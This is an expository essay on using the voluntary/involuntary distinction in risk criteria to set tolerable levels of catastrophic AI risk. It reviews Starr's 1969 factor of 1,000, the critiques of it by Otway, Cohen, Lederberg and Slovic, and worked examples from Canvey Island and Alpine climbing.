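# Voluntary and involuntary exposure as a criterion for how much AI risk to tolerate

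## Risk criteria and the question of who chose the exposure

A risk criterion is a rule for deciding how much danger an activity may create before someone has to reduce the danger or stop the activity. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft have used such rules for decades, usually expressed as a probability of death or of a serious accident. Many allow more risk to people who choose it than to people who have no say in it. Developers and regulators of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have not yet settled on criteria. One open question is whether people who do not use AI should get the same protection as neighbours of a hazardous plant.

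Climbing in the Swiss Alps and living on Canvey Island, beside a cluster of petrochemical works on the Thames, carry about the same estimated yearly risk of death. Gasser (2022), in *Deathly Accidents While High-Altitude Mountaineering in the Swiss Alps*, counted 303 deaths between 2009 and 2021, or 23.3 a year. Estimates from the Swiss Alpine Club imply that there were between 150,000 and 225,000 active climbers over the later part of that period, which puts a climber's yearly chance of dying at roughly 1.0 to 1.6 in 10,000. According to a table in the IAEA Bulletin's *Risques inherents aux differentes sources d'energie*, the Canvey works had an estimated chance of 530 in a million a year of killing a given resident, which safety improvements cut to 130 in a million, or 1.3 in 10,000. Both numbers are uncertain, because nobody has counted the climbers and the Canvey estimate rests largely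 on engineers' judgements about accidents that had not happened, but they are close enough to treat as equal.

A regulator might still leave the climber alone and press the owners of the works. The climber enjoys the climb, chooses the route, and can turn back in bad weather or give up the sport. The resident has no say in how much flammable gas the works store, and would have to sell a house to get away from it. According to *CANVEY*, a study of the islanders' reaction, some 33,000 people lived with these works, and many saw no personal benefit from the industries that created the danger. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial risk, concluded in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that everyone should be satisfied that the controls are adequate, since individuals do not bear such risks of their own free will.

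The obvious objection is that the climber's death would be as great a loss as the resident's, and that the money spent on the works might save more lives on the mountain. So the size of the difference in treatment matters, as well as whether there should be one. The usual measure is the voluntariness factor, which is the risk people accept when exposure is voluntary divided by the risk they accept for the same benefit when it is involuntary. The American engineer Chauncey Starr calculated in 1969 that it was roughly 1,000. A regulator who applied that factor and accepted a risk of 1.3 in 10,000 for the climber would limit the risk from the works to 1.3 in 10 million, close to the yearly chance of death by lightning in Britain.

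Exposure is voluntary when the person knows of the risk, chooses it and could reasonably avoid it. If any of these conditions is not met, the exposure is involuntary.

### Individual and societal risk

Definitions of "risk" differ. Jones (1992), in *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries*, recommends using the word only for the likelihood of a specified event. Otherwise people may call the same installation "high risk" because an accident there would be terrible, and "low risk" because an accident is improbable. HSE prefers to define it as the combination of likelihood and consequences. In practice, safety engineers avoid the disagreement by using two measures that specify both.

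Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a given person. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a large toxic release. In one release out of ten, the wind carries the gas over a village of 400 people, and the gas kills half of them. A villager's individual risk is then 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 20,000 a year.

Societal risk is the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least a given number of people. For the same plant, the probability of an accident that kills 200 or more is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 a year. If the other nine in ten releases drift over farmland and kill two people each, the probability of an accident that kills two or more is 1 in 1,000 a year. Engineers plot these pairs of numbers on an F-N curve, which shows frequency against number of deaths. For one point on the Canvey Island curve, HSE estimated a probability of about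 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, counting serious injuries as well as deaths.

One measure can change while the other stays the same. If the village grows to 800 people, each villager's individual risk stays at 1 in 20,000, but the same cloud of gas would now kill 400. Societal risk also doesn't show who bears the danger. Jones points out that it includes no information about geography, although people downwind of the plant are more likely to die than people upwind. Consent fits more easily with individual risk. A villager can agree to run a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying, but it is hard to see how any one villager could agree, on everyone's behalf, to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing half the village.

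### Risk per hour and risk per year

The climber and the resident came out equal because the comparison measured risk per year. Per hour of exposure, the climber's risk is much higher, since the climber is on the mountain for a few days and the resident may be at home all year.

HSE puts the risk of death from solo rock climbing at 1 in 25,000 hours, or about 1 in 100 a year for someone who climbs for five hours every weekend. The hourly rate comes from 1961 British data, and HSE thought it still applied only to climbing alone. Canyoning, the sport of descending gorges on foot, by rope and by swimming, has a lower hourly rate. *Canyoning Accidents in Austria from 2005 to 2018* puts it at 0.02 deaths per 1,000 hours, or 1 in 407 a year for active participants who spend about 125 hours at it. That estimate rests on nine deaths and an extrapolation from one hospital's patients, and the study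 calls it vague.

| Exposure | Hours a year | Chance of death per hour | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo rock climbing, one hour a year | 1 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Solo rock climbing, five hours every weekend | 260 | 1 in 25,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Canyoning | about 125 | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 400 |
| Living on Canvey Island, always at home | 8,760 | about 1 in 67 million | about 1 in 7,700 |

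Occasional solo climbing is about 2,700 times as dangerous per hour as living beside the works, but the islander is about three times as likely as the climber to die in a given year. Both rankings are correct, but someone deciding whether to go climbing this afternoon needs the hourly figure, while someone who wants to know how a hazard affects a resident's chances of survival needs the yearly one.

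Other units have the same problem. According to HSE's figures for Britain in the late 1980s, driving killed about 25 times as many people per kilometre as flying with a scheduled airline. But an airliner at 800 kilometres an hour covers 16 times the distance of a car at 50, so the ratio per hour of travel is about 1.6. *Mortality in Different Mountain Sports Activities Primarily Practiced in the Summer Season* (Gatterer, Niedermeier and colleagues, 2019) lists 15.6 deaths per 1,000 climbers on Mount Everest and 0.068 per 1,000 rock and ice climbers in the Austrian Alps. The Everest figure covers a single expedition, while the Austrian one covers a year that probably includes several outings.

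The choice of time unit affects any comparison of voluntary with involuntary risk. People tend to take voluntary risks for short periods and to live with involuntary ones continuously. Measuring risk per hour rather than per year therefore makes voluntary risks look larger relative to involuntary ones, regardless of what people accept.

### Users, workers and third parties

Most safety rules classify people by their relation to the technology rather than by what each person has chosen, which is much harder to establish. A user buys or operates the technology and benefits from it directly. A worker makes or runs it for pay, usually with some training in its dangers. A third party neither uses the technology nor works with it but is still exposed to its risk. The standard example is a resident beside a plant, and a limit meant to protect such people is a public-facility standard.

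Third parties may also benefit, though often only slightly. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living below it while much of the benefit goes to people further away. The categories also don't match choice exactly. A miner in a town with one employer has less freedom to leave than the word "worker" suggests, and a passenger who doesn't know about a fault in an aircraft hasn't chosen to run that risk. Someone who works at a refinery and lives next to it is both a worker and a third party. Regulators accept these mismatches because the alternative would be to examine each person's knowledge and options.

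Choosing to use a product or service does not exempt its risks from regulation either. HSE observed in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that regulation often covers even bungee jumping, so that customers do not run needless risks. A customer who consents to the jump has not consented to avoidable dangers such as a badly inspected cord.

### What people accept and what they ought to have to accept

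Researchers have two main ways of finding out how much risk people accept. They can infer it from what people or societies have done, using records of accidents and spending (revealed preferences), or they can ask people, for instance in a survey (expressed preferences). HSE used the first method when it took tables of deaths at work and in sport as a guide to the risks that individuals accept for a personal benefit.

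A death rate reveals a preference only if the people who ran the risk had some idea of its size. Some of Gasser's climbers may not have. Of the 245 who died in falls, 110 were alone or in a group without a rope, 61% of the fatal falls happened on the way down, and Gasser suspects a lack of awareness of the danger. Survey statements have a different weakness, because people can demand more safety from somebody else's factory without giving anything up.

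Even if both methods worked perfectly, they would only describe what risks people accept or demand. 33,000 people went on living on Canvey Island when the estimated risk was 530 in a million a year, but it does not follow that they ought to have had to put up with it. Moving costs money, and some may have stayed because they had no better option. Likewise, a survey in which everyone demanded zero risk would not oblige a regulator to deliver it, since no plant can be free of risk. Deriving a limit from what people accept requires a further premise about what people owe each other, which accident statistics cannot supply. One such premise, which may well be right, is that nobody may impose on others a risk that those others would refuse if they could.

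HSE calls a risk tolerable when society is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly. In 2001 HSE added that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone, because some people might never agree to take it or to have others impose it on them. The resident's objection is therefore consistent with the risk being tolerable in HSE's sense. The regulator can offer that resident a justification, which HSE thought had to come from public discussion and representative institutions, with experts supplying the estimates.

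Writers with very different attitudes to the AI industry agree on that division of labour. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They want regulators to set it through democratically legitimate processes, and they observe that developers currently set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are far more hostile to the AI industry and to AI safety organisations, whom they accuse of taking over decisions about life and death. They also hold that technologists should measure risks and democratic bodies should decide which ones are acceptable.

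### People who do not use AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes, or helps a person cause, deaths or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Campos and colleagues mention cyberattacks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and treat human extinction as the most extreme outcome. Khlaaf and Myers West consider talk of "existential" risk speculative and say it distracts from established safety limits. The question of consent does not depend on who is right about extinction. An epidemic started with a model's help would infect people who had never used a chatbot, and a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's power would endanger its patients.

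A person who never uses AI may thus die in a catastrophe that it causes. The non-user resembles the resident beside the plant, with two differences. First, the resident could move, though at some expense, whereas some AI catastrophes would leave nowhere to move to. Second, the two measures of risk, which differed in the case of the village, coincide here. If, purely for illustration, there were a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an AI system would kill everyone, each person's individual risk would be 1 in 10,000, about the same as a Swiss mountaineer's. Among the mountaineers, that risk results in some 23 deaths in an ordinary year, with no prospect of all of them dying at once. The imagined AI risk would cause no deaths in almost all years, but the catastrophe, if it happened, would kill eight billion people in a single year.

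The criteria now in use for AI take little account of who chose the exposure. Campos and colleagues give, as an example of a stated tolerance, a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This specifies an event and a probability, but not whether the people who lose their water or electricity had anything to do with the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance at which extra safeguards become necessary. These stand in for risk without even stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. The paper lists tying the criteria to actual harms as an open problem. Until that problem is solved, a limit cannot treat users and third parties differently, because a model's score on a test of hacking skill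 is the same whoever the hack would harm.

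## Starr's 1969 calculation

The factor of 1,000 comes from Chauncey Starr's article "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in September 1969. Starr was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, but he had spent much of his career on nuclear reactors. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that he worked on the Manhattan Project and then at Atomics International, which was trying to commercialize nuclear power. He wanted criteria that a government could use to decide how much danger to accept from a large new technology.

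A new technology has no accident record, so Starr looked at the risks society tolerated from old ones. Drivers, manufacturers and legislators had arrived at a yearly number of car deaths by trial, error and correction, without anyone explicitly deciding how many the car was worth. Starr took that number as a revealed preference. If flying, skiing and electricity had gone through the same process, they might share a pattern that he could apply to a nuclear plant.

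### What Starr had to assume

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes the two assumptions behind this method. Starr assumed that national accident records were good enough to reveal consistent patterns of death in the public use of technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to support predictions.

Accident records reveal a preference only if the deaths were counted correctly and their number has settled at a level people would choose to keep, rather than one they were stuck with. Starr thought that individuals reached such a level fairly quickly when they controlled their own exposure. His example was a city dweller who moves to the suburbs for better schools and less crime, and accepts more time on dangerous highways in exchange. If the traffic gets worse, he may move back. When many people adjust this way, the group's accident rate should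 be a fair guide to what its members want.

Starr used "voluntary" to mean this control over the trade-off. In an involuntary activity, a controlling body such as a government agency sets the terms for other people. The agency may take years to learn the effects of its decision, and its members may not be the people harmed. Starr also warned that authorities or dogma could influence what the public accepted. So his method was weakest for involuntary risks, where regulators most need it.

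Starr had to assume that preferences last, because a nuclear plant licensed in 1970 might run for decades. He offered this as a working assumption until economists or sociologists had a better theory.

### Measuring risk and benefit

Starr measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure, which is deaths divided by the total time people spent at the activity. He thought an hourly rate was closer to how people choose activities than a yearly rate, and reported that the two gave much the same results. He measured benefit in dollars a year for the average person involved, using the amount participants spent on voluntary activities and the amount involuntary activities added to a person's income, or some equivalent.

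Starr's voluntary activities were hunting, skiing, smoking and general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The involuntary ones, according to Otway and Cohen, were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Motor vehicles are an odd inclusion. Starr counted them as involuntary because driving had begun as a voluntary sport but had since become an essential utility. That is reasonable for commuters without public transport, but less so for people driving for pleasure.

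For skiing, Starr used figures from southern California in the 1967–68 season. There were 17 days of skiing, with 16,500 skiers a day on the slopes for five hours each, and one skier died. That is one death in about 1.4 million person-hours (17 × 16,500 × 5), or a risk of about 7 in 10 million per hour. A second death would have doubled this estimate. He based the benefit on how many days a year the average skier went and the cost of a typical trip.

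For electric power, Starr treated every American as exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year. He counted deaths from electric shock, electrical fires, mining coal for power stations, and the stations' air pollution, and arrived at about four deaths a year for a million-kilowatt station. If such a station supplied a million people, each of them had a 4 in a million chance of dying from electric power in a year, or about 4.6 in 10 billion per hour.

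Starr estimated the benefit of electricity by asking how much lower national income would be without it. Otway and Cohen explain that he relied on the correlation between a country's energy use and its national product, and assumed that 35% of the energy Americans consumed went into making electricity. His estimate was about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of national product per head.

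| | Skiing (voluntary) | Electric power (involuntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 in a 17-day season | 4 a year per million-kilowatt station |
| Exposure | 1.4 million person-hours | 8.76 billion person-hours, if the station supplies a million people |
| Risk per hour | about 1 in 1.4 million | about 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Measure of benefit | spending on ski trips | income that depends on electricity, about $1,000 a person |

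Per hour, skiing comes out about 1,600 times as dangerous as electric power. Someone who skied on all 17 days ran a risk of 1 in 16,500 over the season, only about 15 times the yearly risk from electricity. For this pair, at least, the hourly and yearly comparisons give different results. The electricity figure also includes coal miners' deaths, so it does not measure only the risk to the public.

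The money people spend on an activity is a rough measure of what they get out of it. *Note on Starr's analysis*, a short archival comment, treats the value of an activity as its monetary cost plus the value of the risk that comes with it. On that view, a skier who pays $200 for a season and also accepts some chance of dying must think the season is worth more than $200. The note finds no general logical reason to suppose that the risk people run is proportional to the money they pay. It also mentions thrill, which can depend on the danger itself, so some skiers might pay less for a safer slope.

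### From two curves to a factor of 1,000

The ratio of 1,600 is close to Starr's factor but is not the same measure, because a skiing season and a year's electricity are not worth the same amount. To compare risks at equal benefit, Starr plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. At a given benefit, the risk on the voluntary curve was about a thousand times that on the involuntary one. He concluded that the public was willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones.

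The result depends heavily on how steeply the curves rise. Starr thought that accepted risk increased with about the cube of the benefit:

R ∝ B³

where R is the accepted risk and B the benefit. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by eight. He took this relation first from mining, where he compared accident rates with hourly wages and found that the accident rate rose with roughly the third power of the wage. By that rule, miners who earned 10% more would have about a third more accidents. He then thought he saw the same slope in his graph of voluntary and involuntary activities.

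Starr's cubic curve could show a large gap between a voluntary activity and an involuntary one even if they were equally dangerous. The average American hunter spent about $83 on hunting in 1965. On Starr's measure, electricity was worth $1,000 a person, about 12 times as much. If hunting and electric power had killed people at the same rate per hour, the cubic curve through hunting would still rise by a factor of about 12³, or more than 1,700, between $83 and $1,000. The graph would then have shown a gap of that size between the two activities.

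The factor of 1,000 is only as reliable as the cubic relation between risk and benefit, and Starr had little data for either. He plotted only a few activities on each curve and assigned no benefit to natural hazards, which left only three involuntary activities with a measured benefit. When Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to the same data, they got different slopes.

Starr described accepted risk as "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)". He believed that advertising was one of the things that influenced how much risk the public accepted, because it made people more aware of an activity's benefits. A company could therefore get people to accept more risk from its product without improving it, and this would appear in the accident records as a stronger preference for the product.

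### Disease as a yardstick

Starr also claimed that people judge how acceptable other risks are against the death rate from disease, which he called a psychological yardstick. In the 1960s nearly 1 in 100 Americans died each year, mostly of disease. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1 death per million person-hours.

His main evidence was driving. He assumed that each registered vehicle carried an average of 1.5 people and ran for 400 hours a year. In the late 1960s the United States had roughly 100 million vehicles and 53,000 road deaths a year, which gives about 0.9 deaths per million person-hours on those assumptions. As more people drove, the hourly risk had fallen and levelled off slightly below the death rate from disease. Because so much of the population drove, Starr thought this level was probably "a true societal judgment" on how much risk the benefit was worth.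 Private flying was still about 20 times as dangerous as disease, and he regarded it as an adventurous sport for a small number of people.

The match with the disease rate could be a coincidence, and Starr did not claim to have shown cause and effect. Nearly everyone used electricity too, but it killed people at only about 1/2,000 of the disease rate. At most, the disease rate works as a rough ceiling on the risk of an activity that most people take part in, and it cannot show how far below that ceiling the risk should be.

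The average death rate from disease also covers people with very different risks. Most people who die of disease are old, so a risk equal to the average is much larger than the risk a healthy young adult already faces. Starr used the Vietnam War as an example. For society as a whole, the soldiers' risk was not very different from the average risk of death from disease, but it was about ten times the normal death rate for men of military age.

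### Starr's own caveats

Starr presented the factor of 1,000, the cubic relationship and the yardstick tentatively, calling them "interesting points" and using qualifiers such as "indications" and "appears". According to Otway and Cohen, later writers often cited the numbers without these qualifiers, and sometimes seemed to treat them as laws of human behaviour.

He also admitted that a method based on history could not distinguish what was best for society from what was traditionally acceptable. Suppose a city had put its dirtiest power stations next to its poorest districts because the residents had no influence at city hall. Starr's method would count the resulting deaths as part of the risk that society accepted from electricity. Anyone who based a limit for the next technology on those deaths would repeat the old unfairness while presenting it as what the public wants.

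### What he inferred for nuclear power

In 1969 Starr applied his criteria to nuclear power. He took the four deaths a year from a conventional million-kilowatt station as the level of risk that society already accepted, and used that level as a standard for a nuclear station. He did not need the factor of 1,000, because he was comparing one involuntary risk with another.

Starr concluded that a nuclear plant designed to meet its owner's economic needs would be far safer than that standard required. As a hypothetical example, an accident that killed 40 people every ten years would average four deaths a year and so meet the standard. But if each accident also destroyed the reactor, the owner would lose the reactor three times in the plant's planned 30-year life. No electricity company would buy such a plant, even if the public accepted the risk.

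The argument works for accidents that ruin both the plant and the neighbourhood, but it is much weaker for equipment that protects only the neighbours. A containment building keeps radioactive material in after the reactor has failed, when the owner has already lost most of the investment. Starr came to recognise this. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and still held that protecting the investment could be a stricter constraint than public acceptance. But he wanted the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set its own requirements for containment and remote siting, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

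That later proposal, Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), also suggested an upper bound on public risk of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 1 in 10,000, because people normally accept that much in routine living. He set the design target far lower, at about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The gap left a margin for error, since engineers can only estimate the risk from a plant's design. Because the danger fell mainly on people living nearby, he wanted them to receive compensating benefits from the plant, counted as part of its operating costs.

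The published figures for the design target contradict each other. The abstract of Starr's article puts the target at 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year and, in brackets, at 0.1 deaths per million people per year. But 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷, ten times as much. The NRC history repeats both figures, and so do Khlaaf and Myers West, who quote them in a footnote as an example of the thresholds they think AI developers have abandoned.

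Starr almost certainly meant 10⁻⁸, and the figure in brackets should have been 0.01. In a RAND Corporation report, *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposals after interviewing many of the people who had made them. They list Starr's target as 10⁻⁸ and remark that his two limits are a factor of 10,000 apart, which would be wrong if the target were 10⁻⁷. For a single reactor with a few thousand neighbours, the difference hardly matters. For a technology that endangered all eight billion people on Earth, a target of 10⁻⁸ would allow an average of 80 deaths a year, and 10⁻⁷ would allow 800.

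Solomon and Nelson worried that the 10,000-fold gap between Starr's two limits might cancel out the benefit of having a numerical limit. The proposals they collected for the annual risk to a person living beside a reactor ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, so Starr's limits covered the entire range. A plant's annual risk of 1 in a million would be 100 times lower than his upper bound and 100 times higher than his target, and it is hard to say what a regulator should conclude about the plant.

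Starr took the target from natural hazards and the upper bound from the ordinary risks of daily life. He did not derive either limit by dividing a voluntary risk by 1,000.

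## Objections to Starr's method and to the factor of a thousand

In 1975 Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen checked whether Starr's data supported the factor of 1,000. Starr had assumed that risk rose with the cube of the benefit. Otway and Cohen kept his figures and his measures of risk and benefit, but used a computer to find the power that best fitted each group of activities.

### Fitting the curves again

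For the voluntary activities, Otway and Cohen found that risk rose as the benefit to the power of 1.8. Doubling the benefit therefore multiplies the accepted risk by about 3.5, compared with 8 under Starr's cubic relationship.

The involuntary curve had only four points, and Otway and Cohen left out the one for natural hazards because it had no measured benefit and could have been placed anywhere on the benefit axis. The remaining three gave a curve on which risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 64. Any two points determine a curve of this kind, which leaves only one to test it.

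With such different exponents, the two curves cannot stay a fixed distance apart. Write the accepted risk as aB^1.8 for voluntary activities and cB^6 for involuntary ones, where B is the benefit and the constants a and c set the height of each curve. The voluntariness factor V is then

V = aB^1.8 / cB^6 = (a/c) × B^−4.2

Otway and Cohen's curves cross where V equals 1. Their exponents imply that V falls by a factor of 2^4.2, or about 18, each time the benefit doubles.

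| Benefit, compared with the crossing point | Voluntariness factor |
|---|---|
| one-tenth | about 16,000 |
| one-fifth | about 860 |
| half | about 18 |
| the same | 1 |
| double | about 1/18 |

A factor of 1,000 holds at only one level of benefit, a little under a fifth of the way to the point where people would accept equal voluntary and involuntary risk. Above that point, they would accept more involuntary risk than voluntary risk, which is hard to believe.

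The choice of factor greatly changes the limit a regulator would set. With a factor of 1,000, the limit for the works on Canvey Island came to 1.3 in 10 million a year. If the works' benefit to a resident were half the benefit at the crossing point, the factor would be 18 and the limit about 7 in a million a year. At the crossing point, the limit for the resident would be the same as for the climber.

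Otway and Cohen would not have wanted anyone to set limits this way. They thought the data too sparse to justify fitting curves, and did so only to test Starr's cube law impartially. They concluded that any numerical relation between voluntary and involuntary risk drawn from these data would be speculative.

### What electricity is worth

The position of each point also depended on how Starr valued the activity. He valued the benefit of electricity at $1,000 a person. Otway and Cohen instead used American statistics, which gave a gross product of $25 billion for electricity, gas and sanitary services together. Even if electricity accounted for all of it, the benefit would be only about $100 a person.

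They did not say which figure was right. One argument for the lower figure is that it is closer to what people spent, which was Starr's measure for skiing and hunting. His figure for electricity counted everything the economy would lose without it, which is bound to be larger than spending.

On Starr's cubic curve, the voluntary risk accepted at a benefit of $100 is one-thousandth of that accepted at $1,000. Suppose that electricity, valued at $1,000, lay 1,000 times below the voluntary curve. If it were valued at $100 instead, it would lie on the curve, and the gap would disappear even though the number of deaths stayed the same. With the refitted exponent of 1.8, the accepted voluntary risk falls by a factor of only 63 between $1,000 and $100, so a gap of 1,000 would shrink to about 16.

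The slope of the involuntary curve would change too. Otway and Cohen did not refit it with the lower value, but it can be estimated roughly. Per hour, cars were about 2,000 times as dangerous as electricity. On a sixth-power curve, risk rises that much when the benefit rises only 3.5-fold. If electricity were worth a tenth as much, the same increase in risk would correspond to a 35-fold increase in benefit, and the exponent would drop to about 2. That is close to the voluntary exponent, so the curves would be nearly parallel and separated by a roughly constant factor, though there is no reason to expect that factor to be 1,000. Moving one point by an amount over which reasonable people could disagree is therefore enough to determine whether a constant factor appears.

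Starr's method also requires deciding what counts as one activity. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked in his *Note on Starr's analysis* whether an analyst should lump all knives together or sort them by length and sharpness. The choice matters even if Starr's cubic rule is exactly right. If half of all hunters spend $50 a year and the other half $150, and both groups fall exactly on the cubic curve, the average hunter spends $100. But the average risk is 1.75 times what the curve gives for $100, because the big spenders' risk is 27 times that of the small spenders. Lumping the two groups together therefore produces a point that appears to break the rule.

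### Miners' wages

Starr's only independent evidence that accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit was his comparison of accident rates with hourly pay in mining. Otway and Cohen objected that only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, since people in safe jobs also get paid. They estimated basic pay in soft-coal mining at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and subtracted it from the wages in Starr's graph. The accident rate then rose roughly linearly with the remaining pay.

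If two mines pay $2.50 and $4.50 an hour, the cube rule predicts that the second will have 5.8 times the accident rate of the first. Subtracting $2 from each wage leaves 50 cents and $2.50, so a straight-line rule predicts 5 times the accident rate. The two rules are hard to tell apart over the range of wages that Starr had, and the exponent depends mostly on what the analyst thinks the money is for.

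The linear relationship is not much better supported than the cubic one. Otway and Cohen also cite handbooks on wage-setting, which attribute at most 10% of total pay to danger. For total pay of $4.50, that is at most 45 cents, far less than the $2.50 they treated as compensation for risk. Most of the $2.50 must have paid for something else, perhaps skill or a strong union.

Larger coal mines generally paid better than smaller ones, yet the smaller mines had more accidents. Connolly and Mazur, whose work Otway and Cohen cite, added figures from other kinds of mining and from several American states. They concluded that the data justified no general relationship between wages and risk, cubic or otherwise.

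### What people knew and what they could choose

A more basic objection, which better data would not have answered, is that people may not have known what risks they were accepting. In *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described giving college students 106 pairs of causes of death and asking which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and by how much. The students were usually right when one cause killed at least five times as many people as the other, but did poorly when the ratio was two or less.

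Some of the students' errors were large. Strokes killed almost twice as many people as all accidents combined, but the students on average judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes. Diseases killed 15.5 times as many people as accidents, but the students' average estimate was only 1.6 times as many. They tended to overrate causes that come easily to mind, such as tornadoes, and to underrate less dramatic ones, such as asthma and diabetes.

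Slovic and colleagues thought these results cast doubt on Starr's idea that disease serves as a psychological yardstick. People who believe that disease kills only slightly more often than accidents are unlikely to be comparing other risks with the true death rate from disease. The experiment is less damaging to the rest of Starr's method, because it tested students' guesses of national totals, and a skier looking down a slope may react sensibly to the danger without knowing any statistics.

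Still, any misjudgement by the people who run a risk distorts the factor. Suppose skiers think skiing is ten times safer than it is. They then believe they are accepting a tenth of the recorded risk, so a recorded factor of 1,000 becomes a factor of 100 in perceived risk. If the public also thinks power stations are ten times more dangerous than they are, the factor falls to 10.

Lederberg's note makes a small concession to Starr. If the danger of an activity varies and people keep spending the same amount on it, the danger probably doesn't matter much more to them than the money does. That seems right for people who have noticed the variation, but people who haven't noticed it would also keep spending the same amount.

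A second problem is that people's preferences can depend on how a researcher measures them. Slovic and Lichtenstein offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a modest chance of a large win. People tended to choose the first but asked a higher price for the second. The result was the same when the experiment was repeated in a Las Vegas casino. Starr used both choices and prices as evidence. He took participation as a sign that people accepted the risk, and measured the benefit by the price they paid.

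Choices also reveal little about people's preferences when they have few options. Slovic and colleagues thought it unlikely that the cars Americans bought showed how they wanted to trade safety against other things, unless buyers knew what engineers could build and manufacturers were willing to tell them, even at some cost to profits. In the accident record, a buyer who would gladly have paid for a safer car, had anyone sold one, looks the same as a buyer who was content with the car he got.

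The same objections apply to more careful studies of this type. The economists Thaler and Rosen compared salaries across dangerous occupations and found that men accepted an extra 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death for about $200 a year. Over a working year of 2,000 hours that is 10 cents an hour, which also suggests that most of Otway and Cohen's $2.50 was not payment for danger. But Slovic and colleagues point out that even this estimate assumes that workers know their risks and are free to take other jobs.

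Otway and Cohen add that physical danger is often a minor consideration. People take risks for prestige, for example, and may worry more about a social failure than about an injury. The effect of danger on people's choices is also hard to isolate. Starr had noticed that more Americans drove as driving became safer. But while participation in driving grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

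### Accidents too rare to learn from

Starr's method assumes that society corrects its mistakes until it reaches a level of risk it is willing to keep. Flood control in the United States suggests that this doesn't always happen. According to Slovic and colleagues, the federal government had spent more than $10 billion on dams and other structures since 1936, while average yearly losses from floods rose steadily. They argue that the dams made people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain, so a flood too large for the dam did far more damage. In 1972, the floods that came with Hurricane Agnes caused over $3 billion of damage in Pennsylvania despite some 66 dams. An analyst who used those losses to infer how much flood risk people wanted would be treating their misjudgment of the risk as a preference for it.

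Floods are fairly frequent, but some hazards are much rarer. A mudflow killed 25,000 people in Yungay, Peru. The previous one in that valley had occurred between 1,000 and 10,000 years earlier, so several generations of careful records would have shown no mudflow deaths. Drivers and legislators plausibly adjust to the results of their decisions because they see them every day. People exposed to a hazard like the one at Yungay may have nothing to adjust to before the disaster happens.

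Nuclear power had the same difficulty. Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on bacteria, raised it within months of Starr's article, in a 1970 *Washington Post* column criticising Starr's treatment of reactors. He compared such studies to the only poker game in town, which people keep playing with shaky data and contrived models because they have nothing better, though they should not expect to win.

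If each severe accident caused ten fatal cancers, Starr's standard of four deaths a year would allow such an accident every two and a half years, far too often for an owner who needed the reactor for 30 years. Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500.

The uncertainty is large enough to reverse Starr's conclusion. If an accident killed 500 people, the standard of four deaths a year would allow one only every 125 years, and an owner satisfied with 30 years of operation before an accident would fall well short of it. On Starr's assumptions, the owner's self-interest protects the public only if an accident kills no more than 120 people, or four for each of those 30 years. Above that number, the public needs a separate limit. No accident record could settle whether a reactor was above or below it. Lederberg also complained that the calculation left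 out harm to unborn children and genetic mutations.

Lederberg also pointed out that he could lower the risk of electrocution at home by paying extra for good wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family to be careful. The cost of these precautions gave some idea of what the lower risk was worth to him. He had no comparable way to buy protection from a reactor, and was not sure where he could emigrate. This is a good objection to applying a risk level from household electricity to nuclear power, but Lederberg overstated the contrast, because Starr's four deaths included deaths from air pollution and coal mining, which better wiring could not prevent.

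### Whether the old balance was a good one

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide prepared for the NRC, uses the term "bootstrapping" for methods that take the risks society has already settled on as a standard for new ones. Such methods assume that the old balance of risk and benefit was a good one, which, as Starr admitted, the accident record cannot establish. On American roads, for example, deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than half since 1969, partly because of federal safety rules, and Americans now drive more. If people had wanted the 1969 level of risk, it is hard to see why they would have accepted half a century of measures to reduce it.

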